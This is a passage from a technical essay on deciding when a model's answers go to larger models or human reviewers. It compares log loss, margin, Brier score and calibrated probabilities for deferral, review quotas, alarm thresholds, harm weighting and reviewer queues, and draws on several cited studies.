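and for the other two groups it gives 0.90. The margin formula gives the same results. With more than two options, the operator would need the two-input recalibration curve described earlier instead.

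These reversals occur because the model's probabilities are wrong. If they were right for every two-option question, the answers most likely to be wrong would also have the highest expected log loss and the lowest expected margin. All three detectors would then defer in the same order, and the operator would not need a detector.

### When users act on the model's probabilities

So far, the damage has depended only on whether the answer was right. Some systems also show users the model's confidence, and users with different stakes then make their own decisions. A wrong probability can harm them even when the answer is right.

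Let r be the model's predicted risk of error, which is 1 minus the probability it assigns to its answer. A user with threshold t checks the answer if r is above t. We measure loss in units where an undetected error counts as 1 and a check counts as t. The avoidable loss is t when the user checks a right answer and 1 − t when the user fails to check a wrong one, since checking it would still have meant a loss of t. The table gives the average avoidable loss for four such users.

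| User's threshold | Group A (stated risk 30%) | Group B (stated risk 1%) | Group C (stated risk 40%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.018 | 0.098 | 0.019 |
| 0.20 | 0.180 | 0.080 | 0.190 |
| 0.35 | 0.065 | 0.065 | 0.333 |
| 0.50 | 0.050 | 0.050 | 0.025 |

A user with a threshold of 0.35 does worst in group C, where the stated risk is 40% but only 5% of answers are wrong, so the user checks every answer. A user with a threshold of 0.02 does worst in group B, where the stated risk is 1%, so the user skips checks that would have been worthwhile.

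An operator who serves many users may not know their thresholds, but can average over them. *A User-Focused Approach to Evaluating Probabilistic and Categorical Forecasts* (2023) shows how to do this with integrals. If the answer is right, users with thresholds below r check it needlessly. If it is wrong, users with thresholds above r fail to check it. With thresholds spread evenly from 0 to 1, the average costs are

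- right answer: ∫₀ʳ t dt = r²/2
- wrong answer: ∫ᵣ¹ (1 − t) dt = (1 − r)²/2

With these costs, the even average is half the Brier score of the model's stated risk, as *Weighted Brier Score* (2024) states. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (Flores, Schiff and colleagues, 2025) gives it as the whole Brier score, but the factor of two doesn't affect comparisons.

Giving each threshold a weight of 1/(t(1 − t)) changes the results to

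- right answer: ∫₀ʳ 1/(1 − t) dt = −ln(1 − r)
- wrong answer: ∫ᵣ¹ 1/t dt = −ln r

In both cases this is the log loss. *Information, Divergence and Risk for Binary Experiments* (2009) traces the idea of building proper losses from threshold decisions back to 1966 work by Shuford and others.

A forecast of log loss is therefore also a forecast of how badly the model's probabilities will serve a particular mix of users. An operator who has to pass those probabilities on unchanged can reasonably defer group C first, because its stated risk misleads the most users. Correcting the probabilities would usually be better. If the model stated the true risks of 10%, 10% and 5%, the average log loss would fall to 0.325 in groups A and B and to 0.199 in group C, and the operator would then defer group C last.

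The choice between log loss and the Brier score depends on the users' thresholds. Log loss gives a threshold of 0.02 about 13 times the weight it gives 0.5, and its weight grows without limit as the threshold approaches 0 or 1. *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) notes that the two scores can therefore rank the same forecasts differently. Here, group B has a better average Brier score than group A (0.098 against 0.130) but a worse log loss, which gives more weight to users with very low thresholds.

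Users' thresholds are rarely spread evenly over the whole range. Richardson describes forecasts of heavy rain, which occurred 2% of the time. The forecasts' Brier skill score, which equals their overall value to users with evenly spread thresholds, was only 0.06. Yet for users with the most suitable thresholds, the forecasts had about 60% of the value of perfect ones. Flores and colleagues therefore propose averaging only over plausible thresholds. With thresholds spread evenly from 5% to 20%, the average costs would be 0.113 for group A, 0.088 for group B and 0.119 for group C. A designer who knows the plausible range could train a detector to forecast this average cost instead of log loss.

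The margin has no such interpretation, because overconfidence increases it. For a model that is right 90% of the time, raising the stated probability from 0.70 to 0.99 raises the average margin from 0.678 to 3.676, and raising the probability further would increase the margin again. A proper loss would be lowest at 0.90. The average margin is therefore a poor guide to how well the model's probabilities will serve people who rely on them.

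### When the fallback can also be wrong

Chow's rule assumes a fallback that is always right. If the fallback is wrong with probability e₂, deferring costs k plus e₂ × d on average, so it pays when

(e − e₂) × d > k

The decision to defer should depend on how much the fallback reduces the chance of error. Suppose a model gets 60% of obscure history questions wrong and the larger model it defers to gets 57% wrong, while on statistics problems the two rates are 20% and 2%. Chow's rule would defer the history questions first, but deferring 100 of them prevents only three errors, compared with 18 for 100 statistics problems.

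Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?*, derive this rule for cascades, in which a model that uses less compute answers first and passes some inputs to one that uses more. They also show that the first model's chance of being right is enough by itself when it ranks questions in the same order as that chance minus the second model's chance of being right. This holds if the second model is equally likely to be wrong on every question, such as when it is never wrong.

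Jitkrittum and colleagues tested what happens when that condition fails. Their first model was a small classifier trained on all of ImageNet. The second was a larger one trained on all of the dog images and a fraction of the others. When that fraction was 100%, using the second model's confidence as well as the first's helped little. When it was only 4% or 2%, the second model specialized in dogs, and a rule based on the first model's confidence alone sent it many images it classified poorly. Using both models' confidence gave much better accuracy for the same share of deferred images.

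That rule has to run the second model on every image, which defeats the purpose of a cascade. Jitkrittum and colleagues therefore trained a small network to predict the benefit of deferring from the first model's output. They tried several targets:

- whether the second model is right minus whether the first is right, which is 1, 0 or −1
- the probability that the second model gives to the correct class minus the probability that the first gives to it
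- the second model's highest probability for any class.

These detectors beat the first model's confidence when the second model was a specialist, when some classes had random labels, and when classes rare in training became common in the test. They gave little or no benefit when both models were generalists. The detector with the right-or-wrong target could also overfit its training data. Its labels contain little information when the models usually agree. If both are right on 80% of images and both wrong on 10%, 90% of the labels are zero.

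The difference in correct-class probability is a softer label, much like the true-class probability that ConfidNet predicts. A difference in log loss or margin is riskier. Suppose a larger model raises the probability of the correct option from 0.60 to 0.99 on one two-option question and from 0.45 to 0.55 on another. Only the second change turns a wrong answer into a right one. But on the first question the log loss falls by 0.50 and the margin rises by 4.19, while on the second the log loss falls by 0.20 and the margin rises by 0.40. An operator who deferred wherever log loss or margin improved most would use the larger model to increase confidence in answers that were already right.

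Routers for language models mostly avoid this by predicting correctness. In Lugoloobi and colleagues' router, for example, comparing two models' forecasts of success gives the difference the rule requires. *Embedding Geometry Shapes LLM Routing* (2026) reports that simple classifiers on one language model's activations can compete with more complex routers. *ReLope* (2026), which covers models that read both images and text, also trains on correctness but changes how the detector obtains its activations.

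*Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) shows that, if the goal is only to minimize errors, a system should defer to a human expert when the expert is at least as likely to be right as the model. Estimating this requires examples of both the expert's and the model's decisions. The expert may also have information that the detector lacks, such as what a patient said during an examination. The detector can then learn which kinds of questions the expert usually answers better, but not whether the expert has decisive information in a particular case.

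Collecting experts' decisions is expensive, so an operator might start with their average error rate for each subject. If doctors get 5% of drug questions wrong and 30% of questions about rare genetic disorders wrong, a model with a 20% risk of error on both should defer to doctors on the drug questions and answer the genetic ones itself. A detector trained only on the model's errors can still estimate the model's risk for this comparison, provided it outputs a probability.

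### Review budgets and alarm thresholds

Many operators can review only a fixed number of answers, whatever the risk. If a team can check 200 answers a day, the operator should send it the 200 riskiest, assuming that all errors do equal damage and reviewers correct every error they see. Only the ranking matters, so the scores don't need to be calibrated. Flores and colleagues distinguish these fixed quotas from decisions that can be made independently, and recommend ranking measures such as AUROC when the size of the quota is unknown. If the operator knows the quota, the share of errors among the 200 answers ranked riskiest is a more direct measure.

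A log-loss or margin detector can fill such a quota without any graded answers. But the operator then can't tell whether the ranking is as bad as it was for the three groups, so grading a sample is still worthwhile. Calibration alone can't fix a bad ranking, as Rabanser notes in *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025).

A quota is also harder to apply when questions arrive one at a time. The operator can't wait until the end of the day to find the 200 riskiest answers, so they have to set a cut-off from recent scores. If users start asking harder questions, the same cut-off might flag 350 answers a day.

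An alarm that should go off whenever the risk exceeds 4% needs calibrated probabilities. If the detector reports half the true risk, the alarm misses every answer whose true risk is between 4% and 8%. *Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (Raghu, Pandey and Pandey, 2026) makes this argument for language-model agents, which work in many steps and may need to hand over to a person partway through. In its experiments, recalibrating the forecasts could change proper scores substantially while barely changing ranking measures.

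An operator can avoid calibration by choosing the cut-off directly. *Decision-Making from Probability Forecasts using Calculations of Forecast Value* describes a way to do this for weather forecasts, by finding the cut-off that would have been most valuable to the user in the past. For a detector, the operator would try every cut-off on a set of graded answers, add up the costs of reviews and missed errors, and keep the one with the lowest total. This works for a forecast in any unit, including log loss, but the operator has to repeat it when the costs change, and it can't correct a bad ranking. On the three groups, this method would choose to review everything.

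One cut-off may also suit some subjects better than others. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) reports that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the estimated probabilities contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each class. If a detector underestimates the risk in chemistry and overestimates it in history, the operator could use a lower cut-off for chemistry than for history. The operator would then need enough graded answers in each subject to set its cut-off.

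### False alarms when errors are rare

Obeso and colleagues' linear detector caught 65% of the hallucinated details at a threshold that also flagged 10% of the supported ones. The share of flagged details that a reviewer would find to be hallucinated depends on how common hallucinations are.

| Share hallucinated | Hallucinations caught | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
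| 20% | 130 of 200 | 80 | 62% |
| 2% | 13 of 20 | 98 | 12% |

The detector separates supported from hallucinated details equally well in both rows. But at the lower hallucination rate, nearly nine out of ten alarms are false, because there are 49 supported details for every hallucinated one.

A threshold can be right even when most of its alarms are false. If a review costs $1 and an error costs $50, checking all 111 flagged details costs $111 and prevents $650 of damage. A low threshold produces many false alarms even when the forecasts are calibrated. At a threshold of 2%, about 98% of the alarms just above it will be false.

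But people may stop responding to warnings. Roulston and Smith's *The boy who cried wolf* includes this in the cost-loss model by assuming that people act on a warning only with probability q. For a risk e, the expected loss is then qk + (1 − q)ed with a warning and ed without one. A warning gives the lower expected loss when e is above k/d, the same threshold as before, as long as q stays fixed.

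If false alarms lower q, a higher threshold can be better. Suppose reviewers who receive the 111 alarms properly check only 40% of them, chosen roughly at random. They will find about five of the 13 hallucinations. A higher threshold might flag only 30 details, nine of them hallucinated, and reviewers who properly check all 30 will find all nine. An operator can measure the share of flagged errors that reviewers find by planting known errors among the flagged answers.

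### Weighing errors by harm

Confident errors have a high log loss and a very negative margin, but neither number reflects the consequences of an error. Ranking answers for review by either one can therefore put harmless errors ahead of dangerous ones. For example, a model that gives a minor poet's correct birth year a probability of 0.001 has a log loss of 6.9, and the mistake may harm nobody. A model that gives the correct dose of a drug a probability of 0.45 and a dangerous dose 0.55 has a log loss of only 0.80.

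Chow's rule already allows for this, because d can differ between questions. The operator multiplies the chance of an error by the damage it would do, as in these invented examples.

| Question | Chance of error | Damage if wrong | Expected damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birth year of a minor poet | 30% | $1 | $0.30 |
| Opening hours of a clinic | 10% | $40 | $4 |
| Dose of a blood thinner | 2% | $20,000 | $400 |

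If a review costs $5, only the dose is worth checking, although it has the lowest chance of error. With a fixed review budget, the operator should rank answers by expected damage, shown in the last column. If review times differ, ranking by expected damage divided by review time is better.

Ranking answers by expected damage requires calibrated probabilities even when the review budget is fixed. The operator multiplies each forecast risk by the damage an error would cause, which varies between answers, so a distortion that preserves the ranking by risk can still change the ranking by expected damage. Halving every forecast would leave the ranking unchanged, since every product would also halve. But suppose a detector turns true risks of 2% and 10% into forecasts of 10% and 20%. If an error would cause $200 of damage in the first case and $60 in the second, the true expected damages are $4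 and $6, but the forecasts give $20 and $12, which reverses the ranking.

A single probability of error is also too coarse when the possible errors on one question differ greatly in severity. Suppose two answers about doses each have a 2% chance of being wrong. In the first, the only likely error is a slightly low dose, which would cause $500 of damage. In the second, half of the errors would be slightly low doses and half would be tenfold overdoses, which would each cause $50,000 of damage. The expected damages are $10 for the first answer and $505 for the second.

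A designer could train a detector to predict the damage, but a few very large labels would then dominate the fit, as they can with log loss. Another option is a second detector that predicts only severe errors, if the training data contain enough of them. Mozannar and Sontag's general formulation covers all of these cases because the penalty for a decision can depend on the question, the correct answer and the answer given, whether the expert or the model answers.

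Confidence affects harm when users can see it. Someone who reads "the dose is definitely 50 mg" may be less likely to look it up than someone who reads "it may be 50 mg". An operator with evidence of this can assign a higher damage value to confidently worded answers. This keeps the effect of the wording separate from the chance of error. Log loss instead combines the model's confidence and correctness by a fixed formula that may not match the real harm.

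### Deferral with a queue of reviewers

Whether a review is worthwhile also depends on how busy the reviewers are. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) models a system in which deferred questions wait in a queue. Deferring a question delays later ones, and the model counts those delays against deferring, so the risk that justifies a review rises as the queue grows.

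In their simulations, the penalty is 1 for a wrong answer, 0.25 for a review and 0.03 per round for each waiting question. Reviewers finish a question in 35% of rounds. If they always finished immediately, the system should defer any answer with more than a 25% risk of being wrong. At the slower rate, the risk has to exceed about 31% even when the queue is empty. The system can apply this changing threshold by comparing it with the probability of error, which a detector that only ranks answers doesn't provide.

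Saketos and colleagues drew 20 answers to each question from Qwen models and used the share that agreed with the most common answer as a confidence score. On two sets of mathematics questions, the score was informative, and a rule that treated it as the probability of being right did well. On the medical questions of MedMCQA, the score was nearly useless. Even when all 20 answers agreed, they were right only 79% of the time for the larger model and 68% for the smaller one. Treating the score as a probability on these questions led to 20 to 65 times as much avoidable loss as the best method that learned the true accuracies from reviews.

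A system that learns from reviews receives the correct answer only for questions that it defers. If the first few answers at some confidence level happen to be right, it may stop sending such answers for review and so get no evidence that many are wrong. The methods that worked best in these simulations therefore set their accuracy estimate for each level below the accuracy observed so far, and narrowed the gap as evidence accumulated. For an operator with a fixed detector, the random checks of unflagged answers described earlier are a similar safeguard.

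The simulated reviewers were always right, so the results show the effect of queues and bad calibration but not of human error.

### What happened when people reviewed uncertain cases

In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of real reviewers by having an AI system and people judge whether 1,918 sentences from the responses of Google's Gemini models were accurate. The AI system searched the web and gave a verdict on each sentence 50 times, and its confidence was the share of valid verdicts that agreed with the majority. The same sentences went to 475 people recruited online, who had no special training in fact-checking.

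| Who judged the sentences | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Individual people | 75.1% |
| Majority vote of several people | 80.6% |
| AI system | 87.7% |
| AI system, with a majority vote of people where its confidence was 0.62 or lower | 89.3% |

The people improved the result even though they were less accurate than the AI overall. On the 280 sentences the system deferred, the AI was right 60.5% of the time and the people 71.3%, a gain of about 30 sentences. On the other 1,638, the published figures imply that the AI was right about 92% of the time and the people about 82%, so deferring those as well would have lost far more than those 30. An operator who applied Chow's rule with cheap reviews, and assumed that reviewers were always right, would have deferred them all.

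Jain and colleagues chose the cut-off of 0.62 because it was among the best on the same sentences they used to measure the gain of 1.6 points, so that gain may be slightly overstated. A range of cut-offs below 0.74 also beat the AI alone, so the improvement didn't depend on that exact value. The confidence score came from repeated verdicts, not hidden activations, so the experiment can't show which training target would best choose which sentences to defer. It does show that a fairly well-calibrated score can find the cases in which weaker reviewers still help.

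The reviewers relied too much on the AI when they saw its explanation, verdict and confidence. Showing them only the search results and quotations it had found avoided this and raised the combined system's accuracy to 91.3%. As the reviewers gained practice, however, the search results stopped helping, and more directive help made their judgements worse. An operator has to keep measuring both the reviewers' error rate and the model's, because the benefit of deferring depends on both.
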